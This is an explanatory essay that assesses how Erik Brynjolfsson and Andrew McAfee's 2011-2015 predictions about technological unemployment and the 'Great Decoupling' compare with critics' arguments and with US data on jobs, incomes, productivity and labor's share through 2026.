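# How Erik Brynjolfsson's warnings about technological unemployment have held up

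## What did Brynjolfsson predict about jobs between 2011 and 2015?

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist who studies how computers affect companies, productivity and work. He was among the first researchers to measure how much information technology adds to productivity, according to the biography attached to his congressional testimony (2019). In October 2011 he and Andrew McAfee, a colleague at the MIT Sloan School of Management, published a short e-book, *Race Against the Machine*. They argued that digital technology was taking over work faster than Americans and their employers could adjust. They developed the argument in a longer book, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), and in essays and interviews up to 2015.

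Economists call the danger they described technological unemployment, which is joblessness caused when technology removes work faster than people find new uses for labor. John Maynard Keynes defined the term in his 1930 essay *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren* and added that it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubted that anyone could count on it being temporary.

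### A recovery without hiring

They had planned a more cheerful book called *The Digital Frontier*, about a "cornucopia of innovation", according to a New York Times story quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment*. They changed course because the job market failed to improve.

The Great Recession officially ended in June 2009. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) noted in their summary of *Race Against the Machine* that unemployment had risen by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009, the largest increase of the postwar period. By 2010 investment in equipment and software was back to 95 percent of its peak, and layoffs had fallen to their old level, but companies were still hiring very few people. Unemployment was above 9 percent in November 2011, when Irving Wladawsky-Berger discussed the book on his blog.

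The unemployment rate is an imperfect guide to such a slump because it counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. If 60 of 100 adults have jobs, 5 are looking and 35 are doing neither, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 65, or 7.7 percent. If three of the five then give up looking, the rate drops to 3.2 percent, although nobody has found a job. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of a population that has a job, stays at 60 percent. But this ratio also falls as a population ages and more people retire, so economists often prefer the prime-age ratio, which covers ages 25 to 54. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mostly cited the broader ratio.

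### The argument of "Race Against the Machine"

Most economists blamed the missing jobs on weak demand after the recession, while others blamed a long slowdown in innovation. Few accepted a third explanation, that machines were ending work altogether. Jeremy Rifkin had made that case in a 1995 book, but low unemployment up to 2007 had done much to discredit it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted to bring a milder version into the mainstream. They wrote that the United States was "in the early throes of a Great Restructuring," in which innovation had sped up so much that it was leaving many people behind.

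Their reasoning starts from the pace of computing. They borrowed an old story from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about four billion grains, roughly the yield of a large field, and after 64 he owes a heap bigger than Mount Everest. They then applied the story to computing, in a passage of their book that WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012) excerpts. They counted from 1958, when US government statisticians first tracked information technology as a category of investment, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, which puts the 32nd doubling in 2006. On this rough reckoning, computing had only just entered the second half of the board, where the growth becomes startling.

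Brynjolfsson and McAfee's favorite illustration was driving, which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had cited in 2004 as a task that computers could not take over. In 2010 Google announced that its modified cars had covered more than 140,000 miles with only minor human input. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that the challenge of automatic driving "has largely been met".

Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that skills, organizations and institutions could not keep up with computing power that doubled every 18 months. When machines replaced farm workers, the workers had time to learn factory and service jobs, and entrepreneurs had time to create those jobs. Digital technology moves faster and affects nearly every industry at once, so they expected a growing share of workers to face technological unemployment unless adaptation sped up. They called for better education and for new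 kinds of companies that would let people race "with machines" instead of against them.

The book had much more evidence on what computers could do than on how they had affected employment. For example, it cited a fall in the number of US sales workers per $1 million of real output, from 2.08 in 1995 to 1.79 in 2002, or nearly 14 percent. But a fall in workers per dollar of output means that productivity rose, and the number of sales jobs can grow at the same time. The figures also stop four years before the supposed turning point of 2006. The economist Arnold Kling liked the book but called it "a bit short on empirical evidence" in a review for Econlib.

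The authors claimed less about the slump itself than their title suggests. They accepted that the business cycle, offshoring and taxes mattered. The New York Times, in a summary that MIT News reproduced, reported their view that a faltering economy explained much of the job shortage and that technology had "sharply magnified the effect".

### The Great Decoupling

Brynjolfsson came to rely most on a chart that plots labor productivity (output per hour worked) against the number of jobs over time. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) describes the two lines rising together for decades after the Second World War and separating from 2000, when productivity kept climbing and employment weakened. A fuller version in McAfee's slides adds output per person and median family income, and sets every line to 100 in 1947 to make their growth easy to compare.

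Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the separation the Great Decoupling. The economist Jared Bernstein, who had drawn their attention to it, called it the "jaws of the snake". The number of jobs in the United States grew only about 2 percent in more than twelve years, from 132.6 million in December 2000 to 135.6 million in May 2013, according to Conversable Economist's *Technology and Job Destruction* (2013).

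The Great Decoupling was about pay as well as jobs from the start. In *How to survive in a tech-driven economy*, a December 2012 essay in The Christian Science Monitor, Brynjolfsson and his co-author wrote that wages had suffered even more than job growth. The average household earned less, after inflation, than in 1997, they wrote, and wages had fallen to a record low as a share of the economy while profits had reached a record high. The employment-to-population ratio had dropped by more than five points in the recession and had since regained only half a point. The Great Decoupling therefore covers two gaps, one between productivity and jobs and one between productivity and typical incomes, and one could last longer than the other.

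The chart also doesn't identify a cause, and critics at the Breakthrough Institute soon disputed its starting date, saying the gap began to open more than 30 years back. The obvious alternative explanation to technology was trade, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) addressed in *The Second Machine Age*. They accepted an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment. But they wrote that manufacturing employment in China had itself fallen by about 25 percent since 1996, while output there rose by 70 percent. Their argument that automation was shrinking the factory workforce in both countries is a fair reply about factories, but it doesn't explain why total employment, most of it outside factories, weakened so abruptly.

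### How technology could cause lasting unemployment

Most economists thought the idea of lasting technological unemployment was mistaken, because two centuries of mechanization had left people with more work than ever. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave their fullest answer in *The Second Machine Age*, arguing that such unemployment could result from inelastic demand, rapid change or severe inequality.

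Inelastic demand is the easiest to put into numbers. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that the makers of some good double their productivity and pass the whole saving on, so that the price halves. If *e* is constant, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 2^*e*. Each hour of work now yields twice as much, so the labor needed changes by a factor of

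2^*e* ÷ 2 = 2^(*e* − 1).

With *e* = 0.5 the factor is 0.71, so an industry that employed 100 people needs 71. With *e* = 1.5 the factor is 1.41 and it needs 141. With *e* = 1, sales double and it still needs 100. The book's example of *e* below 1 is artificial light. Its price has fallen more than a thousandfold since people used candles and whale oil, but each halving of the price less than doubled the amount people bought, so spending on it fell.

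The whole economy may not behave like the market for lamps, because people who save money on lighting spend it on something else. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought this reply good "but not airtight". Keynes had expected people to eventually want little more and to cut their working week to as few as fifteen hours. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that this would hardly be an economic problem.

They took more seriously the argument that technology can change too fast for the economy to adjust. Workers who lose one kind of job need time to learn another, and entrepreneurs need time to invent it. If this takes ten years and technology has changed again by then, the adjustment may never finish, and total unemployment would stay high even though each spell of it is temporary.

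Inequality troubled them most. In theory a worker whose skills have lost their value can always find a job at a low enough wage, but that wage might be a dollar an hour, or nothing, because few people will pay to hear an amateur sing a song when they can buy Mick Jagger's recording. People refuse work below some wage, and if no employer can think of a profitable use for them above it, they stay unemployed indefinitely. *Race Against the Machine* had linked inequality to joblessness differently, in a passage Kling quotes at length. Technology moves income toward highly skilled people, who may save more or take more leisure, while less skilled people lose their jobs and drop out of the workforce, so total demand falls. More government spending could in principle offset that fall, but it would do less for someone whose skills nobody wants at a living wage.

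All of this shows that lasting technological unemployment is possible, but only data could show whether it was happening. Jobs and productivity had diverged for about fifteen years, whereas they had grown together for two centuries before that. The authors wrote that "we can't know for sure" which period is the better guide. They bet on the recent one because of what they had seen in laboratories and driverless cars.

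### The forecasts in order

Brynjolfsson was consistently firm in his predictions about technology and much less certain about jobs. In the January 2012 summary, he and McAfee expected computing to keep advancing at the same pace for at least another decade, and economic disruptions to grow with it. They thought better skills and institutions could prevent mass joblessness, and in the closing pages they were "hugely optimistic" about the digital economy as a whole.

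They made their boldest prediction on the subject in a December 2012 essay. They conceded that tax policy and globalization had contributed to the decoupling, but predicted without conditions that the Great Decoupling "will only accelerate" and is "not going to reverse course", because digital technology would keep advancing. The forecast depends entirely on that reason. If the recession had caused much of the decoupling, the decoupling could reverse even as computers kept improving.

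Brynjolfsson sounded different six months later, when he told MIT Technology Review in June 2013 that he was confident technology was behind both the healthy growth in productivity and the weak growth in jobs. Asked about the future, he said, "I don't know whether we can recover, but I hope we can." McAfee was gloomier and did not expect the lost jobs to come back. In a McKinsey interview from about the same time, *Charting technology's new directions*, Brynjolfsson saw "no guarantee" that new jobs would appear, then wondered whether more wealth for less work would be so bad if everyone shared in it.

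The conference abstract *The Great Decoupling* (Brynjolfsson 2014) said that the advances and their economic consequences were "likely to accelerate in the coming years". *The Second Machine Age*, from the same winter, predicted that people good at coming up with new ideas would keep their advantage over machines "for some time to come". It listed writing good software among the things computers could not do, and called all attempts so far "abject failures".

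By 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw the main danger as further off than they had before. Their Foreign Affairs essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* took up the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison between workers and horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads and the telegraph spread. After the combustion engine arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. Economists who dismiss fears about automation often invoke the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied that somebody in 1900 could have said the same about horses. Human wants may be endless, but machines rather than people might satisfy them.

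But they thought people were better placed than horses, because people want some services from other people and can own capital, vote and revolt. They thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labor "within the next decade", or before about 2025. Over the longer term, they saw "a real possibility" that labor as a whole would become less relevant, but said that the record of past predictions should discourage anyone from trying to say how fast.

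None of these statements comes with a number for unemployment or wages, and only the last has anything like a deadline. Four claims are still definite enough to check:

- **The decoupling continues.** After 2012 productivity keeps pulling away from employment, and does so faster than before.
- **Typical incomes stagnate.** The median household or worker gets little of what rising productivity brings.
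- **Technology is a main cause.** Trade, policy and the recession matter, but they cannot account for the weakness in jobs and pay without it.
- **Human labor matters less in the long run.** Machines do not take over by 2025, but at some later point the economy needs much less human work.

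## Why did critics say technology was not to blame for the lack of jobs?

Hardly anyone denied that jobs were scarce after 2000, but many economists disagreed about why. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT who studies how computers change occupations, thought there was little evidence that technology was to blame. Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research group, wanted more automation and feared that "neo-Luddites" would slow it down. Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, blamed bad economic policy and worried that talk of robots made low pay look inevitable.

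### Machines or weak growth?

Autor told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that employment had sagged since 2000 but that "no one knows the cause". He saw little evidence linking the sag to computers and doubted that technology could change total employment so abruptly. He also doubted that productivity had risen strongly. If it hadn't, a sluggish economy could explain the missing jobs.

Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute put a similar idea into numbers, which Bernstein (2014), in *Before blaming the robots, let's get the policy right*, presented to a wider audience. Output equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked, so in terms of growth rates:

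job growth = output growth − productivity growth.

This came to 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5 percent a year from 1989 to 2000, and 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. Slower output growth accounts for three-quarters of the drop. Bernstein wrote that if output had kept growing at 3.3 percent, the country would have had about seven million more full-time jobs. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because he had helped make the Great Decoupling chart famous.

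The equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why output slowed. If machines put people out of work and those people then buy less, technology could have slowed output too. Bernstein asked why businesses would adopt technology that led to less growth. This is a weak objection because a single company gains from cutting its wage bill whatever happens to total demand. His better evidence is that business investment slowed in the 2000s, and that large trade deficits and a housing bubble could also explain weak demand.

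Autor (2015) also argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that if computers were taking over skilled work, companies should have been buying more of them. But spending on information-processing equipment and software was only 3.5 percent of GDP in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. Computing power had become far cheaper since then, however, so a smaller share of GDP could buy much more of it.

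Atkinson and his colleague Ben Miller tested this more directly. A machine that lets a company produce as much with fewer people raises labor productivity, so a wave of such machines should make productivity grow faster. Miller and Atkinson (2013), in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, found that productivity growth had slowed after 2000 and again after 2007, while unemployment rose. Mishel's figures show a small acceleration between the 1990s and 2000–2007, so only the later slowdown is clear. But that slowdown came when Brynjolfsson and McAfee were most worried about jobs. They could have replied that workers who lose good jobs often move into less productive ones, which lowers average productivity. That would help explain low pay, but not unemployment.

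In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Roger Pielke Jr. objected to using labor productivity to measure technological progress, because it also rises when companies give each worker more equipment or lay off their least skilled staff. He used total factor productivity instead, which is the growth in output that added labor and capital do not explain. If labor and capital both grow by 2 percent and output grows by 3 percent, total factor productivity grows by 1 percent. With this measure, the break around 2000 disappears. Total factor productivity and private employment grew together for about three decades after 1947, and since then employment has grown faster.

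But Pielke's measure can miss the very thing in dispute. Economists calculate the growth of total factor productivity roughly as

output growth − (2/3 × growth in hours) − (1/3 × growth in capital),

where the weights are the approximate shares of income going to labor and capital. Suppose companies cut hours by 3 percent, add 6 percent more machinery and produce as much as before. The result is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. Machines have replaced people, yet total factor productivity has not changed, while labor productivity has risen by about 3 percent. Pielke is more convincing on the recession itself. He cites the economist John Fernald, who found that labor productivity held up then mainly because hours plunged, leaving more capital per worker, and because low-skilled workers lost their jobs first.

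### Demography and Chinese imports

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's chart compared productivity with the number of jobs, and Miller and Atkinson saw no reason why the two should grow together. The size of a workforce depends mainly on how many people are of working age and how many of them want jobs. In the 1970s and early 1980s, employment grew fast even though productivity grew slowly. Women had been entering the workforce for 30 years, and job growth was bound to slow once that expansion peaked, with or without computers.

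Atkinson also cited the rising number of retirees when he debated McAfee in September 2013. McAfee replied that technology was only one cause of the decoupling, alongside globalization, outsourcing and tax policy, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013).

Demography is a strong objection to the chart, but it explains the slump poorly because populations age gradually, whereas the share of adults with jobs fell by five points in a single recession. Miller and Atkinson accepted that the real question was whether people in the workforce could find jobs. They cited a McKinsey Global Institute study of the United States from 1929 to 2009, in which employment fell while productivity rose in 8 percent of five-year periods and only 1 percent of ten-year periods. But the 71 ten-year periods overlap, so they amount to about eight separate decades. Booms also tend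 to raise both employment and productivity, regardless of how automation affects jobs.

Miller and Atkinson also pointed out that employers eliminated fewer jobs in 2011 than in any year since 1995. Brynjolfsson and McAfee could agree, since they had noticed that layoffs were back to normal and were puzzled that companies weren't hiring.

Autor's research identified Chinese imports as another possible cause. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States rose sharply. Autor and several co-authors found that this competition reduced employment in the American factories that made similar goods and in the businesses that supplied them. In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, a January 2026 interview with Sara Frueh, Autor said that more than a million manufacturing jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2007. He called this a small number for the US economy,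 though devastating for the southern counties that lost their main industries. It is also small beside the seven million jobs in Bernstein's calculation, so imports can explain a good part of the job losses in manufacturing but much less of the national shortfall.

Miller and Atkinson put more weight on trade. They thought the best explanation for the weak recovery was that American industry had lost ground to foreign competitors, and that each lost factory job led to further job losses elsewhere. But trade and technology are hard to separate. As Autor noted, better computers and communications made it cheaper for companies to run production across several countries, so technology helped move some of the jobs that went to China.

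### Where the savings go

Miller and Atkinson's main argument was that even if machines had eliminated many jobs, the money companies saved by automating would create jobs elsewhere. An insurance company that needs fewer clerks may cut its premiums, and its customers can spend the difference in restaurants and bookstores, which then hire. If the savings go to the remaining workers as higher wages, or to shareholders as profits, they spend the money too. If people save it, interest rates fall and businesses invest more. Miller and Atkinson wrote that anyone who counts only the lost clerks commits the lump-of-labor fallacy.

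They acknowledged that the last step works only "assuming that the economy is not in recession". When they wrote, the recession was officially over but unemployment was still above 7 percent, so there was good reason to doubt that extra saving would lead to extra investment. Some of the studies they reviewed also found a delay. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball found that companies use less labor immediately after a technological improvement, and that their use of labor returns to normal as output grows.

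Brynjolfsson and McAfee also did not commit the fallacy. They knew that when goods get cheaper, people spend the money they save. In "Choosing a Future," his 2014 review of *The Second Machine Age* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Atkinson accused them of claiming that consumers would run out of things to want. He replied that a family on $50,000 a year would be "ecstatic" to see its income double and would easily find ways to spend it. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee had worried less about consumers running out of wants than about workers whose skills nobody would buy at a living wage. New spending helps those workers only if it pays for something they can do better or more cheaply than a machine.

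Atkinson thought there was plenty of such work. ITIF had sorted American occupations in what he called a back-of-the-envelope analysis and concluded that only about 20 percent of jobs were likely to be easy to automate over the next decade or two. He also expected progress in computing to slow, because silicon chips might reach their physical limits as soon as 2020.

### The work machines leave to people

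Autor explained that partial automation can make workers more valuable because most jobs consist of many tasks, and when machines do some of them better, the remaining human tasks often become worth more. He borrowed the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Suppose a product takes ten steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. If nine steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, all nine succeed only 39 percent of the time. A worker at the tenth step who improves from 90 to 95 percent saves about two products in every hundred. If machines raise the other nine steps to 99 percent, all nine succeed 91 percent of the time, and the same improvement saves between four and five products, making the worker's care more than twice as valuable.

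His real-world example was the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but teller employment grew from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run because each one needed over a third fewer tellers. But banks opened many more branches, partly because of deregulation, and tellers spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards.

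Autor warned against generalizing from the tellers. A construction worker who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator is worse off when excavators arrive. Even workers with the right skills may gain little if many others can easily acquire them, or if customers don't buy much more as prices fall. The argument also assumes that machines leave some important task for people to do.

Autor accepted that computers had already hurt many people. Computers are good at routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as rules, and these tasks were common in bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory jobs that paid middling wages. The result was job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid work grew while the share of middle-paid work shrank. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. But the total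 number of jobs can grow even as that share falls. "Jobs can change a lot without there being huge changes in employment rates," Autor told MIT Technology Review.

The Economic Policy Institute's *The Robots Are Here and More Are Coming*, a review of *The Second Machine Age*, disputed even this milder account. It argued that polarization had not occurred in the 2000s, because jobs in the upper half of the pay scale had grown no faster than those in the lower half. In a footnote responding to a related paper by Mishel and others, Autor called the evidence for polarization in employment "unambiguous" but left open how much it explained wages. His own data show that the best-paid fifth of occupations gained no share of employment between 1999 and 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the view that computers steadily raise demand for skilled workers.

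The Economic Policy Institute's strongest argument was about pay. The wage gap between college graduates and other workers had widened by only 5 percentage points since 1995, after widening three times as much in the previous 16 years. If digital technology were driving inequality by rewarding education, the gap should have grown faster as the technology spread. The institute's researchers attributed two-thirds of the rise in top incomes to executive pay and the expansion of finance. However, computers could hold down pay at the bottom without widening the college gap. Autor had a "strong hunch" that people who lost middle-paid jobs after 2000 had crowded into low-paid service work and kept wages there from rising.

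### Does history guarantee new jobs?

Most of the critics also pointed to the past. Bernstein repeated a thought experiment by the economist Alan Blinder, in which an adviser to Thomas Jefferson learns that farming, which then employed 90 percent of the workforce, will employ 1.5 percent in 2013. The adviser wrongly predicts mass unemployment. "We never have run out of jobs," the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz told MIT Technology Review.

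This record is good evidence that workers can adapt to machines with narrow abilities, including most of the computers in use between 2000 and 2012, but it doesn't prove that they can adapt to every machine. Farm workers found new jobs because tractors could not run a shop or keep accounts. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make the same point by comparing workers with horses, since demand for horses kept growing until engines arrived.

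Miller and Atkinson wrote that history "does not necessarily disprove" the fear of running out of work. They added that if machines also learned to deal with new information and solve unstructured problems, "it is hard to imagine why labor would be useful", but they thought this was unlikely to happen for decades. Autor also cautioned in 2015 that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. He expected judgment and common sense to remain hard to automate. One of his examples of a task people perform without being able to state the rules was writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do routinely.

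The people whom the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "the alarmed" expect AI to replace human intellect in many fields within a few years. If they are right about the technology, the past movement of workers from farming into other jobs is little reassurance, because there may be no large category of mental work for people to move into.

### The critics on AI

Atkinson has barely changed his mind. Atkinson (2023) told a Senate forum that AI would bring gradual and manageable change, and repeated the charge of a lump-of-labor fallacy. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk from computers, and had ranked insurance underwriters among the most threatened. Atkinson reminded senators of that ranking and said the number of underwriters had grown by 16.4 percent from 2013 to 2021. He conceded that language models might affect some knowledge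 jobs more than earlier technology had.

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, Atkinson (2025) answered a prediction of heavy job losses with "Won't happen." He saw no reason to expect AI with general human abilities soon, if ever. Most of his examples of safe work, such as childcare, policing and plumbing, require someone to be physically present. This defense is narrower than the one he and Miller offered in 2013, which also relied on machines struggling with unstructured problems.

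He has also argued that the feared losses are small. In a comment quoted in ITIF's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), he said that eliminating half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labor market turnover. But in much of that turnover, someone else fills the job a worker leaves, which can't happen when the job is eliminated. ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) gives an estimate that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and contributed to only 12,700 layoffs, though a count of layoffs doesn't include companies that just stop hiring.

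In ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), Atkinson bet $100 that the United States would have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than in September 2025. He could win the bet even if AI lowered the pay for those jobs or made them harder for young people to get.

Autor's position has changed more. Autor (2022), in *The labor market impacts of technological change*, traced four decades of research and concluded that economists' traditional optimism about technology had "eroded" as their understanding improved. He declined to make a darker prediction because he thought people could still shape how they used AI. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, include the complete obsolescence of human labor among their scenarios.

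In the interview with Frueh, Autor said that nobody really knew how many jobs AI had eliminated, since hiring was slowing across the economy and employment of software developers had peaked months before ChatGPT appeared. He still did not expect the country to run out of jobs. He feared that AI would make hard-won expertise worthless, as phones had done to taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, and that people who lost skilled work would find only jobs that paid much less. If a million jobs disappear and a million others appear, he said, the new jobs usually go to different people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee raised a similar concern about inequality in 2014, although Autor expected the harm to show up more in wages than in unemployment.

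## What happened to US jobs, pay and productivity after 2012?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted in December 2012 that the Great Decoupling would speed up. Over the next seven years, American companies added about 16 million jobs and the unemployment rate fell by more than half. The table gives annual averages, with jobs and productivity rounded. The income row comes from the Census Bureau's *Real Median Household Income in the United States*, which adjusts for inflation.

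| | 2000 | 2007 | 2012 | 2019 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.6% | 8.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Prime-age employment-to-population ratio | 81.5% | 79.9% | 75.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% (November 2026) |
| Private-sector jobs, millions | 111 | 116 | 112 | 128 | 136 (November 2026) |
| Labor productivity, 2017 = 100 | 72 | 87 | 96 | 104 | 119 (early 2026) |
| Median household income, 2025 dollars | 73,560 | 74,810 | 69,070 | 85,320 | 87,460 (2025) |

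### Did the decoupling continue?

The gap between US productivity and private employment narrowed between 2012 and 2019, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee had expected it to widen faster than before. From 2000 to 2012, productivity rose by about a third and employment by about 1 percent. From 2012 to 2019, productivity rose by about 8 percent and employment by 14 percent. With both series set to 100 in 2000, the gap was 32 points in 2012 (133 versus 101) and 29 points in 2019 (144 versus 115).

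This comparison is a little unfair to Brynjolfsson and McAfee because 2012 was a bad year for jobs, and some rebound was likely whatever the effect of computers. Comparing years when the economy was strong avoids the problem. Between 2000 and 2007, productivity grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than private employment. Between 2007 and 2019 the difference was about 0.6 points, so the forecast fails this test too. The gap between productivity and employment had doubled from about 16 points in 2007 to 32 in 2012, which suggests that the recession accounted for much of what they saw in their chart.

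Productivity and private employment have diverged again since 2019. Productivity had risen by about 15 percent by early 2026. Private employment rose by just over 5 percent, from 129.1 million in December 2019 to 135.9 million in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Total Private*. The gap between the two is now about 43 points, wider than when Brynjolfsson and McAfee issued their warning.

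But this time people are not short of work. The labor economist Guy Berger (2026) reported in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the prime-age employment ratio was 80.7 percent in November 2026. That was five points higher than in 2012 and slightly higher than in 2019. The number of jobs is growing slowly largely because the number of potential workers is also growing slowly. The adult population grew by only 0.4 percent in the year to November 2026. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, and Berger remarked that such a figure would have set off fears of a recession two or three years earlier. Miller and Atkinson had objected in 2013 that nobody should expect productivity and the number of jobs to grow together, and the years since 2019 support their view.

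### Household income and labor's share

The Great Decoupling was also about pay. Median household income fell 6 percent between 2000 and 2012, then rose 24 percent by 2019, much faster than productivity. Households earned more partly because more of their members had jobs.

Changes in the survey exaggerate this recovery. The Census Bureau redesigned its income questions, which raised measured median income for 2013 by about 3 percent, and its fact sheet *Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance Coverage* (2026) advises caution when comparing years. The pandemic disrupted the survey in early 2020, when the Bureau was asking about 2019 incomes. Poorer households were less likely to respond, and Bureau researchers estimated that this inflated the 2019 median by nearly 3 percent. After adjusting for both changes, the median still rose by around 16 percent, about twice as much as productivity.

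The recovery stalled after 2019. CBS News reported in *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* that median income that year was only 2.5 percent higher than in 2019. The 2019 figure was overstated, so actual growth was somewhat higher. In *The average American hasn't gotten any richer over the last 5 years*, Christopher Rugaber (2025) attributed the stall up to 2024 to the burst of inflation after the pandemic. He also noted that in 2024 the highest-earning households made healthy gains while middle and lower earners gained little. Inflation explains a stall that began in 2020 better than automation does, but the uneven gains fit what Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote about inequality.

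From 2000 to 2025, median household income rose by 19 percent and productivity by more than 60 percent. Not all of that difference went to the rich. Statisticians adjust household income for consumer prices and productivity for the prices of everything businesses produce, and consumer prices have risen faster. The income figures also leave out employers' spending on health insurance. Andrew Goodman-Bacon and Richard Liu (2026), in *What's in a median?*, point out that more households now contain only one adult, which holds the median down even if each adult earns more. They add that the median can stay steady while inequality grows.

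Labor's share of income is a more direct measure of whether workers or owners receive the gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for nonfarm businesses by dividing workers' pay and benefits by the value of output. It averaged about 64 percent from 1947 to 2000 and fell to about 58 percent by 2010. It changed little from 2012 to 2019, then fell to about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest on record.

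Brynjolfsson and McAfee were therefore right that workers were getting a smaller share of income, and it is even smaller today. It is less clear whether technology is the reason. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), traced about a third of the published decline to the way statisticians estimate the earnings of self-employed people. They thought the leading explanation for the rest was that companies had moved labor-intensive production abroad.

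### What low unemployment can and cannot show

In 2019 the unemployment rate was 3.7 percent, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs was back at its 2007 level. These figures are strong evidence that most people who wanted work could get it, and they rule out lasting mass unemployment in the 2010s. They don't show that the jobs were as good as the ones people had lost, or that everyone had gone back to work. About 89 percent of men aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2000, compared with roughly 86.5 percent in 2019.

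The unemployment rate can also fall when employment doesn't rise. It fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same year, employment fell from 163.8 million to 163.6 million, and the labor force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about a million. If the same share of adults had been in the labor force as a year earlier, and all the extra people had been looking for work, the rate would have been about 5.0 percent. The Bureau updates its population estimates once a year without revising earlier months, so these counts are not perfectly comparable.

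Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute wrote in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment had fallen in November for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labor force. The monthly figures partly support this, since the number of unemployed people fell by 200,000 but only 22,000 more people had jobs. But the number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job also fell, by 547,000 to 5.5 million, so the people who left were probably not mostly frustrated job seekers. Counting those 5.5 million as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4.0 to 7.0 percent. That is a more cautious estimate of how many people lack work, though many of the 5.5 million are ill, studying or caring for relatives and could not start a job immediately.

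Aging has the opposite effect on the broad employment ratio, making the job market look worse than it is. The World Bank's *Employment to Population Ratio for the United States* puts the share of all adults with jobs at 63.5 percent in 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose method differs slightly, put it at 59.3 percent in November 2026. The broad ratio thus fell by about four points, while the prime-age ratio fell by less than one. Most of the difference comes from retirement and young people staying in education longer. Judged by the broad ratio, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case would have continued to look strong long after most prime-age workers had found jobs.

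National averages also don't show what happens to particular industries and towns. Financial companies cut 129,000 jobs between May 2025 and November 2026, but the unemployment rate fell. When demand is strong, other employers can hire as many people as one industry lays off, although they may hire different people in different places.

### Robots and local jobs

The best evidence that automation eliminated jobs comes from comparing places. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots in 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. The country added about one robot for every thousand workers in that period.

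Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure. They took the share of local workers in each industry before robots spread, multiplied it by the growth in robots per worker in that industry, and added up the results. A zone full of car factories scores high because carmakers bought many robots, while a zone that depends on tourism scores close to zero.

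American manufacturers might have bought robots because of something else that was also hurting their workers, such as a local labor dispute or falling sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries, most of which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. The spread of robots in Danish or Italian factories reflects progress in robotics and has little to do with conditions in Michigan. They also checked that the most exposed zones had not been declining before 1990, and they controlled for imports from China.

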